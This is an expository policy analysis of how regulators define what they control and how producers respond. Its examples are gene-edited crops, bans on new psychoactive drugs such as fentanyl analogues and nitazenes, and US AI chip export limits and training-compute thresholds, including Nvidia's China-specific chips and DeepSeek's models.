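According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and gene-edited plants remain under the existing GMO rules until then. Before the regulation applies, the Commission must adopt detailed rules on the information breeders have to submit. It may also update the equivalence criteria by delegated act as science advances, the same kind of power that legislators removed from the AI Act's definition of AI.

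Two court challenges are pending. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported in September that Slovakia had sued in the Court of Justice, and that a German organic breeding association and others had sued in the EU's General Court. Slovakia argues that all such plants are GMOs under the 2018 ruling and must follow the same rules as other GMOs, according to SAFE (2026), a consumer group that supports the lawsuit. This argument looks weak on its own, because the judges in 2018 were interpreting a directive, which legislators can change, and the new regulation still defines these plants as genetically modified. Slovakia would do better to show that the exemption breaches a higher principle, such as the EU treaties' commitment to precaution.

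### Arguments for each approach

Rules based on method are easy to enforce for most transgenic crops, because a laboratory can look for DNA that does not belong in the species. Supporters often cite this as an advantage, but these rules are much harder to enforce for gene editing. The EU's network of GMO laboratories, cited in the preamble to the new regulation, found that when plants have identical DNA, no test can show whether the change came from editing, conventional breeding or nature. An inspector who finds the altered DNA letter in a herbicide-tolerant wheat has to rely on the breeder's records to tell whether the breeder needed authorisation.

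Uncertainty is a better reason to consider the method. Regulators know less about the side effects of a new technique than about those of one breeders have used for decades, and a faster technique gives them less time to notice mistakes. They also cannot list in advance every trait that might cause trouble. But this reason weakens as regulators gain experience with the technique, so a rule based on it should have a review date.

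Some people object to the method itself. *Joint letter to ENVI MEPS Committee vote on May 5* (2026), from organic and other groups, calls for labels on all food from the new techniques and tracing along the whole supply chain, so that farmers and shoppers can choose. A rule based on traits cannot give them this choice, because two plants with the same trait may have come from different methods. The lack of a laboratory test need not rule out labels. Free-range eggs look like any others, so inspectors check the farm instead. Under the new regulation, category 1 seed must carry a label, but food made from it need not. Shoppers who want to avoid such plants can buy organic food, whose producers may not use them.

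A shopper who objects to inserted genes may be satisfied if breeders switch to chemical mutagenesis. The switch doesn't address concerns about herbicide use, because farmers also spray herbicide-tolerant crops bred this way. A rule based on traits addresses those concerns better, because it covers herbicide-tolerant plants whichever method produced them and leaves breeders little to gain from changing methods.

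The drawback of a trait-based rule is that someone has to examine each new plant. Officials need to know which traits are normal for each crop before they can decide whether a new one is novel, and then they need evidence from field trials on how it behaves. A small breeder with an unusual but harmless bean may have to pay for tests that a method-based rule would not require, and may decide to breed a more ordinary bean instead.

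## New psychoactive drugs: bans by name, structure or effect

A government can ban a drug by describing what it is made of or what it does, which is much the same choice it faces in regulating crops. Most drug laws describe particular molecules, but many different molecules can produce the effect buyers want, such as calm or energy. Chemists can therefore alter a banned drug slightly and sell the new version legally. Officials call these drugs new psychoactive substances, although some are decades old, and British shops used to sell them as "legal highs".

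Manufacturers, rather than users, usually decide to switch to a substitute, and users may not know about it. In 2023, for example, Swedish authorities seized fake oxycodone tablets that contained metonitazene, a much more potent opioid.

### Four definitions of an illegal drug

The simplest way to define which drugs are banned is to list them by name. China did this in 2017 when it controlled carfentanil and three other fentanyl analogues, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's notice *China Announces Scheduling Controls Of Carfentanil And Other Fentanyl Compounds* (2017). Fentanyl is a medical painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, and its analogues are drugs with a related structure.

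When drugs are banned by name, the prosecutor needs a laboratory to confirm that the seized powder is on the list. This keeps trials simple, but adding a drug to the list is slow. Before the DEA can list a drug permanently, American health officials must evaluate eight factors, including its pattern of abuse and its risk to public health. The DEA also has a quicker, temporary procedure. In GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, DEA officials said that even this typically took over a year for each new analogue, and that more analogues appeared in the meantime.

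A class definition describes a family of structures. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily placed "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I, the strictest category of American drug control, and defined them by five kinds of change to fentanyl's structure. The class includes thousands of chemicals (Congressional Research Service, 2021), some of which may not exist yet. A prosecutor has to prove that a drug's structure fits the definition, but not that the drug affects anyone. Congress extended the order repeatedly and made the class ban permanent in July 2025.

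The Federal Analogue Act of 1986 combines structure with effect. It lets prosecutors treat an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if they can prove all of these:

- Its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
- Its actual, claimed or intended effect is substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug.
- Someone intended it for human consumption.

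In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court added that the defendant must have known either that the substance was controlled or which features made it an analogue.

Chemists have no agreed measure of "substantially similar", so each side can bring its own expert and each jury decides the question anew. The Justice Department has found such cases slow and the verdicts inconsistent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025). *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues*, also from the Service, points out that some drugs may also fail the test because their effects are unpredictable or resemble those of several classes of drug.

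Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines the substances it covers by their effect rather than by their chemical structure. It covers any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, unless the substance is exempt. The Act bans making, supplying, importing and exporting these substances, but it bans possessing them for personal use only in prison.

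Prosecutors prove that a seized drug is psychoactive by matching it to a reference sample and relying on laboratory tests of that compound. In a supply case they must also show that the defendant knew or should have suspected that the drug was psychoactive, and at least ignored the risk that someone would take it for its psychoactive effect. Purpose therefore matters under the Act, as it does under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a hardware shop may sell glue to someone mending a chair.

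| Definition | What the prosecutor must prove about the drug | How a new drug might escape |
|---|---|---|
| List of names | It is on the list | Almost any change to the molecule |
| Chemical class | Its structure fits the description | A molecule from another family |
| Analogue Act | Its structure and effect are both substantially similar to a listed drug's, and it is for human consumption | A different structure with the same effect |
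| 2016 Act | It can affect the mind and is not exempt | Only if prosecutors cannot prove the effect |

### Counting new drugs

The EU's drugs agency (EUDA) collects reports of substances that European laboratories have not seen before. The annual count rose from 48 in 2011 to 101 in 2014, stayed at 98 in 2015, and fell to 66 in 2016 and 51 in 2017. In 2025 it was 50, according to EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026), and the agency was monitoring 1,050 substances in total.

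The rise is consistent with chemists making new drugs faster than governments could ban them by name. EUDA attributes part of the later fall to legal controls in Europe and in the countries where the drugs are made, because the fall was clearest among the groups that governments had targeted, such as fentanyl derivatives. A general loss of interest in new drugs would not explain that pattern. However, EUDA's *Understanding Europe's drug situation in 2026* (2026) also describes a "reactive replacement strategy", in which producers switch to newer drugs as governments control the old ones.

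The count shows how many new substances appear, but it is a poor guide to how much people take. In 2024 it was roughly half its peak, yet EU authorities seized or recorded as imports a record 55 tonnes of new substances, up from 41 tonnes the year before. Five substances made up almost 90% of that quantity. A class ban can stop chemists from producing 20 minor variations of a drug and still leave the market to one successful drug.

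Cannabis substitutes show how hard it is to tell from timing whether a ban led to a new drug. China controlled synthetic cannabinoids as a class in July 2021, and supplies to Europe fell. There are signs that some manufacturing of these drugs then moved to Europe. In 2022 a different group appeared, the semi-synthetic cannabinoids, which producers first made by modifying compounds from the cannabis plant. The first was HHC, which came under international control in December 2025. European laboratories had identified 40 semi-synthetic cannabinoids by the end of that month, so nearly all must have arrived before the control, although EUDA describes the others as following it. National bans on HHC may have encouraged some of them, and sellers may simply have wanted new products.

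### What followed the fentanyl bans

China had controlled fentanyl variants by name, which left Chinese companies free to export variants that were not on its list. On 1 May 2019, after American lobbying, China began controlling fentanyl-related substances as a class. Chinese officials said this would "completely block the loopholes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China to regulate all fentanyl drugs, keeping promise to Trump* (2019).

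American figures on fentanyl analogues can make class bans look more effective than they are. Police and other agencies reported 7,058 encounters with analogues not listed by name in 2016 and 2017, and 787 in 2018 and 2019, a fall of 89%. The second figure excludes 11 analogues that the DEA listed by name shortly before its class order. GAO counted 5,065 reports of those 11 in 2018 and 2019, and including them brings the total to 5,852 and the fall to about 17%. This comparison is still rough, because the earlier figure leaves out analogues that the DEA had listed before a laboratory received the sample.

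The number of newly invented fentanyl analogues is better evidence. The DEA identified 26 in the 25 months before its order and 12 in the 30 months after it. The 12 later ones also spread much less. Laboratories reported one earlier analogue, acryl fentanyl, more than four times as often as all 12 combined.

DEA officials thought class control was the main reason for the drop in new analogues. GAO did not try to establish the cause, since it had only two years of data on encounters after the order. Officials also named other influences, including prices, the availability of other drugs, better detection and changing police priorities. Direct shipments of fentanyl from China to North America also fell sharply between 2017 and 2019, according to *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care*. If the total for all of 2019 was already tiny, much of that fall came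 before the Chinese class ban.

American traffickers did not need a legal substitute. Deaths involving fentanyl rose in 2018 while deaths involving its analogues fell. Selling fentanyl without authorization was already illegal, so its traffickers were openly breaking the law rather than switching to a substitute. Federal courts sentenced 895 people for trafficking fentanyl in the 2019 financial year and 3,639 in 2024. In 2019 and 2020 combined, they sentenced three people for substances covered only by the class order.

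EUDA reports that another family of opioids, the nitazenes, has largely replaced fentanyl derivatives in Europe since 2019. The fentanyl class bans did not cover nitazenes because they are not modified fentanyls. A Swiss company developed nitazenes as painkillers in the 1950s, but no regulator approved them. *Nitazenes* describes only two appearances outside research, in Moscow in 1998 and Utah in 2003, before laboratories in Europe, Canada and the United States identified isotonitazene in street drugs in 2019.

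*Activation of μ‐opioid receptors by MT‐45* warned in 2020 that China's controls might lead to a compensating increase in synthetic opioids unrelated to fentanyl. Because the warning came before the increase, it is better evidence that the controls were the cause than an explanation made up afterwards, though it still isn't proof. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)*, from 2026, says only that the American and Chinese bans "have been associated with" the new opioids.

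The arrival of nitazenes in Europe is hard to attribute simply to China's ban, because isotonitazene had reached the EU by April 2019, the month before the ban took effect. Producers might have been preparing for the ban, or reacting to the American order of 2018 and China's earlier listings. They also had reasons to sell nitazenes whatever the law's wording. The drugs are so potent that a small parcel contains many doses, which makes smuggling cheaper and harder to detect. Researchers cannot easily compare Europe with a market unaffected by the ban, because Chinese producers sold worldwide.

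The next round of controls gives somewhat stronger evidence. China listed 46 psychoactive substances by name in July 2024, and a year later it controlled all nitazenes as a class. An official of its narcotics commission said the government did this because substitutes for the 46 had appeared (Wang, 2025, *China to regulate all nitazene-related substances*). The official was explaining the government's decision, not the producers' motives, but a regulator who watches an industry switch within a year has fairly good grounds for calling the new drugs substitutes. Britain had already adopted its own class definition of nitazenes in January 2025, according to the United Nations drugs office (UNODC, 2025).

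EUDA sees preliminary signs that China's class control may substantially reduce the supply of nitazenes to Europe. It considers orphines, another opioid family, a possible replacement, and recorded 18 deaths with confirmed orphine exposure between June 2024 and January 2026. European authorities had already seized over 5 kilograms of orphine powder in 2024, so the class control cannot have started the shift to orphines, but it might speed it up. The Taliban's ban on growing opium poppies has greatly reduced Afghan production since 2022, and if Europe runs short of heroin, dealers may turn to synthetic opioids regardless of China's controls.

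### Britain's ban by effect

Britain's 2016 Act was supposed to end this cycle, because a new molecule with the same effect would be illegal to sell from the day someone made it. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compared surveys, police records, laboratory samples and local studies from before and after the Act took effect in May 2016. It had no comparison group, because the ban covered the whole country at once. Ministers also moved many synthetic cannabinoids under the older and stricter Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 in December 2016, so the effects of the two laws overlap.

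The clearest change was in open sales. Police forces found that 332 retailers had stopped selling the drugs and that 31 "head shops", which sold drug paraphernalia and legal highs, had closed. By the time the Act took effect, 85 of the 104 British websites thought to have been selling the drugs had shut, dropped the products or said they had moved to the EU. The National Crime Agency suspended seven of the other 19, and only three were still active in August 2017.

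The Act was not responsible for all the closures. In Scotland, an enforcement operation under other powers had almost ended the retail trade in October 2015. Shops in Northern Ireland had also stopped selling before the Act began.

Use in the general population fell as well. In the Crime Survey for England and Wales, the share of people aged 16 to 59 who had taken a new psychoactive substance in the past year fell from 0.7% in 2015/16 to 0.4% in 2016/17, or from about 244,000 people to 143,000. Among those aged 16 to 24, it fell from 2.6% to 1.2%. Both rates were unchanged a year later.

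Nearly all of the fall was among people who also used other illegal drugs. The Home Office inferred that higher prices and lower availability had deterred them, since people who already bought cocaine were unlikely to be troubled by illegality. One Scottish charity reported that the price of synthetic cannabinoids had risen from £7 to £12 a gram over three years, and that of stimulants from £10 to £30. The Act also covered nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, but the share of adults using it stayed at about 2.3%.

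It is unclear whether the people who stopped took something else instead. The survey found no significant rise in the use of any other drug between 2015/16 and 2016/17. But even if all 100,000 or so had moved to cannabis, which 6.6% of adults already used, cannabis use would have risen by only about 0.3 percentage points. Use of Class A drugs, the most strictly controlled group, rose the following year, but it rose across most age groups and not mainly among the young adults who had given up new substances.

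A household survey also misses people who are homeless or in prison, and the evidence about them is less encouraging. Drug workers reported large falls in some places and no change in about half the areas surveyed. In a small group of homeless users in Exeter, the share who took the drugs regularly fell from 61% in July 2016 to 25% the following February, as prices rose and users saw others react badly. The share of Scottish prisoners who said they had used the drugs in prison rose from 11% in 2015 to 18% in 2017, although the Act had made possession there a crime.

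Street dealers seem to have replaced the shops for vulnerable users. Researchers in Manchester reported that dealers appeared almost immediately, often close to the old head shops. Drug workers elsewhere described people going back to heroin or strong cannabis, but nobody counted how many. In the Crime Survey, the share of users whose latest supply came from a shop fell from 25% to 13%, while the share who got it from a stranger rose from 2% to 8%. These figures are not strictly comparable because the later survey's question included nitrous oxide.

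A study by Europol and the EU drugs agency found that British vendors' sales on the dark web fell briefly around the time of the Act, then grew faster than the EU total.

New drugs continued to appear after the 2016 Act, though possibly more slowly. A British government testing programme found eight new substances in 2016/17, the same number as in 2015/16. A Welsh laboratory project found 73 new psychoactive substances in the year after the Act, compared with 128 in the year before. The Home Office suggested that makers still had a reason to invent new drugs because other countries used narrower laws and because the 1971 Act carried heavier penalties. The maximum sentence for supplying a drug covered only by the 2016 Act is seven years in prison, compared with life for a Class A drug, so a new molecule can still shorten a seller's sentence even though it no longer makes the sale legal.

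The Home Office concluded in its review that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Transform's *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), from a charity that campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, described the same review as an admission of "extensive failure". They disagreed largely because they were judging different things. The Act did well at ending open sales and probably reduced casual use, but it did much less for the people most at risk, who had the strongest reasons to find another supplier. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Have legislative changes curbed use of ‘legal highs’?* includes a similar concern, that closing head shops would not end the problem.

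Later events suggest that the government did not consider the effect-based ban sufficient by itself. Ministers made nitrous oxide a Class C drug in November 2023, which made possession for recreational use a crime. Reuters reported in June 2026 that nitazenes were linked to 195 deaths in England and Wales in 2024, nearly four times the number in 2023. The 2016 Act already banned the supply of any nitazene that the older law had missed, but the January 2025 definition covering nitazenes as a group added possession offences and the heavier Class A penalties. The Home Office later told Parliament it had no plans to change either law substantially, so Britain now bans drugs by name, structure and effect.

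### The cost of a broad definition

Coffee affects mental functioning by stimulating the nervous system, so without exemptions the 2016 Act would make selling it a crime. The Act therefore exempts food, caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, tobacco and medicines, as well as activities such as health care and research. By 2018 the Home Office knew of no legitimate trade that the Act had harmed, and ministers had not needed to change the list of exemptions.

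The exemptions make the Act workable, but they also move it away from the aim of reducing harm. The Act bans the sale of a new stimulant even if it turns out to be safer than alcohol, which is exempt. Caution about untested drugs could justify this, but a legislator who wanted the law to follow the evidence on harm would want looser rules for the stimulant and stricter ones for alcohol.

Some defendants who sold nitrous oxide have challenged the definition in court, arguing that the gas was an exempt medicine because doctors use it for pain relief. In *R v Chapman* (2017), the Court of Appeal rejected this argument for canisters that were not made for medical purposes and that the sellers intended for recreational use, and held that courts must decide such questions case by case. In *R v Rochester* (2018), it confirmed that the gas can produce a psychoactive effect.

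Other defendants challenged the laboratory evidence on synthetic cannabinoids. The usual tests are done *in vitro*, outside a living body, but the Act defines a psychoactive substance by what it can do to a person. Several Crown Court judges accepted the tests. A new compound is harder for the police, who may have to commission tests before deciding whether to prosecute.

A class definition avoids arguments about effects, but it can cover drugs that have none. US officials have found that two fentanyl analogues, both outside the class, have no potential for abuse. They do not know how many others are harmless or medically useful. In 2021, the US health department was unsure whether it could ever evaluate the whole class, because that would include substances nobody had identified. Civil rights groups told GAO that a defendant could go to prison for selling something with no harmful effect,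 because prosecutors no longer had to prove one. Under the Analogue Act, a defence lawyer could have contested the drug's effect.

Schedule I status also makes it harder to find out which drugs are harmless. Scientists need institutional, state and federal approval to study a Schedule I drug. The DEA approved all 28 researchers who applied to study fentanyl-related substances between 2018 and GAO's report, and the median federal review of a complete new application took about two months. But officials and research groups said collecting every approval for a Schedule I drug could take more than a year, and some scientists might study something else. The law that made the class ban permanent in 2025 eased some of these rules, such as by letting one registration cover related research sites.

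## Limits on AI chips and training compute

Regulators cannot describe a dangerous AI model as precisely as a drug law can describe a banned molecule. Governments that want to limit who can build the most capable models have therefore relied on technical proxies, which are measurable properties that stand for a capability or risk. The main ones are the speed of the chips a company may buy and the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model.

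Officials like these numbers because they can check them early and easily. An inspector can look up a chip's speed in the manufacturer's published specifications, but can't tell from the chip whether the buyer will use it to design missiles or recommend videos. A developer can estimate the arithmetic in a training run before it starts, when there is no model to test. But as Wang and colleagues point out, properties that are easy to measure are often poor proxies for harm.

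### The limits of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first general limits on AI chips for China. The bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, wanted to keep advanced computing from China's military and surveillance programmes. Exporters needed a licence for any chip that met both of these conditions, and officials would normally refuse it:

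- The chip can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.
- Its processing performance is at least 4,800. This is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores exactly 4,800. The data rate matters because developers split a large training run across thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging partial results. If the links are slow, the chips spend more time idle.

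The rule applied to chips regardless of type, including graphics processors, "neural processors" and chips that compute with light, so a company could not avoid it by switching to another type. But it covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by lowering either number.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lowered the data rate. Its A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 GB/s, narrowly meeting both conditions. The A800, the version for China, had the same processing performance but exchanged data at 400 GB/s. According to The Express Tribune, Nvidia said the chip "meets the US Government's clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, before the bureau published the rule, because officials had already told Nvidia in August that it would need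 licences for its best chips.

In 2023 Nvidia did the same with the A100's successor, the H100. The Chinese version, the H800, kept the H100's processing performance of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* reported the H800's data rate as around 300 GB/s, citing Reuters, but Nvidia would not confirm the details. Engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek later gave the rate as 400 GB/s, down from 900 GB/s on the H100.

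Nvidia named the rule as the reason for the design, and the specification it reduced was one that the rule measured. This is much stronger evidence that a rule led to a product than there is for Scotts's bluegrass or Veritone's Track. It is less clear whether this counts as evasion, because officials who set a numerical limit accept that companies will sell products below it. The officials who set this one had apparently misjudged how useful those products would be.

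### The October 2023 rule and the H20

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI". It dropped the condition on data rates and used two measures: total processing performance (TPP), which is essentially the old performance score, and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Performance density makes it harder for buyers to get the same power by combining many small chips.

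The new rule covered a data-centre chip if it met any one of these conditions:

- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

For the less powerful of these chips, an exporter could notify the bureau and wait 25 days for an answer instead of applying for a licence.

The A800 and H800 both had a TPP above 4,800, so Nvidia could no longer sell them freely in China. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market* describes the new range the company's engineers then produced, led by the H20. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 limit. Its area is roughly 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, just under 3.2.

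The bureau also dropped the condition on data rates, which allowed Nvidia to restore the faster links between chips that it had removed from the earlier models. The H20 exchanges data with other chips at 900 GB/s, the same rate as the H100. The rule set no limit on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, and the H20's is higher than the H100's, at about 4,000 GB/s against 3,350.

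Nvidia adapted a gaming card as well. The 2023 rule exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if they were not designed or marketed for data centres. The RTX 4090 scored about 5,300, so Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for China, which scored about 4,700.

### Why the H20 was good at running models

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) from memory. When it serves only one user, the chip spends most of its time reading parameters rather than calculating.

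A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, and a chip must read all of it to generate each token. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can generate about 4,000 / 70 = 57 tokens per second. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can generate about 48. At 57 tokens per second, the H20 uses only about 3% of its arithmetic capacity, so the capacity that Nvidia removed makes no difference to its speed here.

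The H20's advantage disappears when a server answers many people at once, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them, and arithmetic speed becomes the limit. In this example, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 2,100 tokens per second, and the H100 at about 14,000. The H100 becomes faster at around 44 simultaneous users, although this ignores the memory each conversation takes up.

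In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens together, so its arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it works. A developer would need almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. Verdict (2025), citing Bloomberg, reported that the H20 could not match Nvidia's best chips in training but was suitable for running AI services.

The H20 therefore had about 15% of the H100's performance for training and 120% for answering one user. Officials who cared only about training could call the rule a success, but running models also matters for military and surveillance uses. It is also now part of training, because developers teach models to reason partly by having them write many trial answers and rewarding the good ones. The H20 is well suited to writing those answers.

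### From the H20 to rented chips

In April 2025 the US government restricted the H20 by name. Nvidia told investors that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its data rate between chips, or a combination of the two. Officials also restricted AMD's MI308, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for that quarter and a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It then developed another chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, with much slower memory than the H20's.

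The restriction on the H20 did not last long. In July, as part of a trade truce, the United States signalled that it might allow sales again (Fortune, 2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further in January. Exporters still needed a licence, but officials would consider each application on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 is well within those limits, and AMD's MI325X only just fits, with a TPP of about 20,900. The regulators seem to have fitted the limits to existing chips this time. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which the government had restricted nine months earlier.

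The new policy's conditions limited shipments of a chip to China to half the number sold for use in the United States. They also required an independent American laboratory to test the chips and buyers to screen remote users.

| Rule | Limit | Chip sold under it | The chip's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Both 600 GB/s between chips and performance of 4,800 | A800 (2022) | 400 GB/s; 4,992 |
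| October 2022 | Same | H800 (2023) | About 400 GB/s; about 15,800 |
| October 2023, data-centre chips | TPP of 4,800, or 2,400 with density 1.6, or 1,600 with density 3.2 | H20 (2024) | TPP 2,368; density 2.9 |
| October 2023, other chips | TPP of 4,800 | RTX 4090 D (2023) | TPP about 4,700 |
| April 2025 | The H20's memory bandwidth, data rate between chips, or a combination | RTX Pro 6000D (2025) | Memory bandwidth about 1,400 GB/s, against the H20's 4,000 |
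| January 2026 | Case-by-case review below TPP 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s | H200 (an existing chip) | TPP about 15,800; 4,800 GB/s |

Chinese companies could also use the restricted chips without importing them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Megaspeed International built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold computing capacity to Chinese technology companies. This arrangement exploited a gap in where the rules applied, which a lower limit on chip performance would not have closed. New Orleans police exploited a similar gap when they received face matches from an outside group.

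In May guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for companies headquartered in China, including those companies' operations abroad. A November rule dealt with chips that Chinese companies rent. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says the rule aims to prevent circumvention of export controls through data centres in third countries.

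According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the November rule requires suppliers anywhere to have a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies.

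Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. The new limit is based on who uses the computing power, which is closer to the government's concern than where the chips are. But it is still a fixed threshold, and a Chinese company could try to stay under it by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres.

### What DeepSeek did with the H800

In December 2024 DeepSeek published a technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a language model it had trained on 2,048 H800 chips. The company said the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this cost $5.6 million, excluding staff, earlier experiments and the price of the hardware. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

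The slower links made the work harder. DeepSeek's engineers limited how far data had to travel between groups of chips, had chips calculate while data was in transit, and set aside up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. These measures took skill and some computing capacity, but the H800 kept enough of the H100's function to train a model near the frontier.

This is good evidence of residual function, though it comes from the company's own account. It is weaker evidence about the H20 and the later rules. The H800 was more than six times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic, and Nvidia could sell it freely in China only until the 2023 rule, which addressed the weakness that V3 later made widely known.

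### Did the controls still limit China?

A country can train a good model and still have too few chips to train many of them or serve them to hundreds of millions of people, so one successful model does not show that the controls failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China 15%. The data covered perhaps a fifth of the world's capacity at most, and American companies would probably have led even without controls.

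The trade in rented and smuggled chips also suggests that the legal substitutes were not enough. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Companies would have had little reason to pay smugglers, or to rent chips a thousand miles away, if the H20 had met all their needs.

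The cause of China's chip shortage in 2026 is harder to identify, because at least part of it was China's own choice. An estimate that attributed all of it to American rules would be too high. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, and that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. But in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them. Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while the American company xAI had put about 100,000 H100s in a single cluster in 2024.

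### Counting the arithmetic in a training run

Other laws measure how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, on any chips. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, times the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

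The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers who train models with more than that must publish information about them, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

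The US government briefly used a similar threshold, also 10^26, for exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced controls on the parameters of some advanced models that developers had not released publicly. According to Morrison Foerster, the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

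Training V3 took about a third of the compute specified in the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of that in California's. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train the original GPT-4, released in 2023, which put it above the EU's threshold. V3 did better than GPT-4 on most tests, so within two years that level of capability no longer required exceeding the threshold.

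### How a capability gets below the line

Better algorithms can partly substitute for restricted chips and computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in a little over two years.

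Distillation copies an existing capability with less compute. A developer has a strong "teacher" model write answers and then trains a smaller "student" on them. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1 to train a student with 32 billion parameters. The student scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same small model by trial and error, without a teacher. The teacher was below the AI Act's compute threshold, so DeepSeek did not get around the Act, but the same method would work with a teacher above the threshold.

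Legislators partly anticipated that developers could use distillation to stay under compute thresholds. The AI Act's preamble counts the computation that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, but it does not mention the much larger amount used to train the teacher model. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 expressly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

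A developer can also use more computation when people run the model. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its o1 model solved 74% of the problems in the same competition with one attempt at each. It solved 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring system chose among 1,000. The training was identical in all three cases, so neither the EU's count nor California's would have changed. This is expensive because the developer or user pays for the extra attempts on every question. It works best where someone can recognize a correct answer.

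### Avoidance or ordinary progress?

Developers would have reasons to use all these methods even without laws on computation, because the methods make models cheaper or better. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because the company was getting better results from the later stages of training. OpenAI is unlikely to have done this to avoid the EU AI Act's computation threshold, since both models were probably far above it.

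DeepSeek-V3 looks like ordinary progress too, at least in relation to training thresholds. Its training used well under 10^25 operations, and the model came out eight months before the EU's duties for such models began. The chip controls gave DeepSeek an extra reason to be efficient, but a start-up with 2,048 chips would have wanted to save computation anyway.

If developers were deliberately keeping models under the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations, many models should fall just below it and few just above, as the H20 chip falls 1% below its limit. Internal plans to end a training run early, with the law listed as a reason, would be stronger evidence, but no such case has become public.

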